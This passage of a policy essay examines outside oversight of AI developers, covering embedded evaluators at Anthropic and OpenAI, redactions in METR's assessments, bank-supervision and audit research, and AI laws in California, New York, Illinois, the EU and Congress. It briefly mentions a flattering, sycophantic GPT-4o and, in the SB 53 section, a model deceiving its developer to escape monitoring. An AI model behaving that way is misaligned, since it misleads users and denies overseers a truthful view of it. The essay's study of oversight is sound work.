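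Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to Apollo's summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This rule protects readers from office gossip, but much of the evidence in the Meta case was one employee telling another what the chief executive wanted. Under the same rule, an assessor who heard an employee mention a "Mark decision" could not have published it without Meta's attestation or another way to establish it.

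Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues it falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. This seems right based on Transluce's own description, though Transluce also says a fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

### What METR has found so far

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a knowledgeable outsider can find flaws in a safety argument that a reviewer would miss by checking only that a risk report exists. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the way Anthropic had reached it. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion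 on the report's evidence alone, but later tests of the model supported it.

The terms can also prevent an assessor from publishing what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that assessment, which is broader than the set categories it described in October. METR was allowed to say so, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

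A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the missing parts. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a reply dated December 4 because they could speed up other developers. White accepts that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The reason is plausible, since the assessment was about how fast Anthropic's research is moving. METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and rivals would value information on how a company achieves that.

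Still, the redactions remove much of the benefit that Cotra had claimed for outside investigations six weeks earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argued that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so assessors should mainly produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and other companies could copy what works. They could also tell which assessors are competent and which are too friendly.

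Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly out of concern that METR is too friendly with the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. The point about authority is hard to dispute. On independence, METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and added in November that the company's models may have passed a threshold. A captured assessor would probably have avoided both statements. But METR accepted the company's overall conclusion on catastrophic risk in both reviews, and redactions prevent outsiders from checking how hard it challenged the company.

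Anthropic compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners, and researchers have measured the effects of bank supervision. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors because of how they ranked by size in their district. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. Supervisors' closeness to a bank may also affect how strict they are. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) followed banks that state and federal supervisors examined in turn, and found that federal supervisors downgraded them about twice as often. State supervisors seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and the study didn't find that they were seeking jobs at the banks. Both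 kinds of supervisor have legal powers that METR lacks, so the first study is a reason to expect some benefit from government evaluators, but only a weak reason to expect it from evaluators a company invites in.

Embedded assessors could well have found a penalty applied to the wrong text, since Apollo will see records of how OpenAI intervened in training and METR can examine the model at several points in a run. They might also have asked why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. They could not have helped at CarCorp or IBM, which had no embedded assessors. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. The product company chooses that software, including the tools and payment limits, often long after the assessors have left.

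Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. The published terms do not require Anthropic or OpenAI to delay anything.

### What the law requires

A legal duty would be harder to withdraw than an invitation. In early December 2026, the main rules and proposals stood as follows.

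| Rule | Status | Most relevant duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; registration is open | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
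| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | A quality management system and technical records |
| SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, describes the New York and California duties. New York's apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is small for these companies, but the deadline means somebody must decide within three days whether an event counts as an incident, which is itself a scope decision.

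The definitions in California's SB 53 exclude most of the cases described so far. Critical safety incidents include death or injury from loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Catastrophic risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. A tester who thought HH was too flattering, or a Meta employee worried about romantic chatbots, would have to rely on other laws. The statute also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This would have helped someone like Dave if his concern had been severe enough to qualify.

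Illinois goes further by requiring audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first such requirement in any state. Auditors could discover that a developer had skipped a model review required by its own framework, which was the issue in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. They would have less to say about an ordinary product choice that the framework doesn't mention. Who selects and pays the auditors will also matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings,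 the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. This is good evidence that independent audits can change what companies do, at least when auditors are measuring something as definite as emissions.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing CarCorp's problem. It classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers will need written procedures for design, testing, data labeling and later modifications, and a clear statement of which managers are responsible. They must also explain the main design choices in a technical file, including "what the system is designed to optimise for". A European CarCorp would therefore have to write down its target variable and defend it. But providers of credit systems check their own compliance, so Waldman's warning applies. If the team wrote the file just before launch, it would only describe a decision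 made months earlier. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Credit systems fall under the earlier date.

The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The liability rule could reach further into product work than the evaluators would, because a company that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to care about every tool it connects to that agent. The evaluators would need a clear idea of what to look for. The judge in New Mexico refused to appoint a monitor at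 Meta partly because the state had been vague about what the monitor would look for. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could fund embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence.

### Delay, and what product teams know

More review would also slow down repairs. OpenAI's first repair to the flattering GPT-4o was a quick change to the system prompt. If every prompt change had needed three days of review, users would have had the flattering version for those three days. A company can let staff undo or restrict a feature immediately and review the change afterward, but require review before they add one. However, restrictions can also cause problems, as the list of blocked terms that broke other systems at one company did.

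Product teams also tend to know the system best. A data scientist on the project saw that the celiac model's target was wrong, and IBM's developers understood which tool could leak which data. A review board that met once a month would probably have missed both problems. Even NASA's four-level review depended on the project engineers. This knowledge is a good reason to have the team write the records and propose the pass marks, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone whether a change needs review or a failed test matters. Those decisions depend less on knowing the system and more on being willing to miss a deadline.
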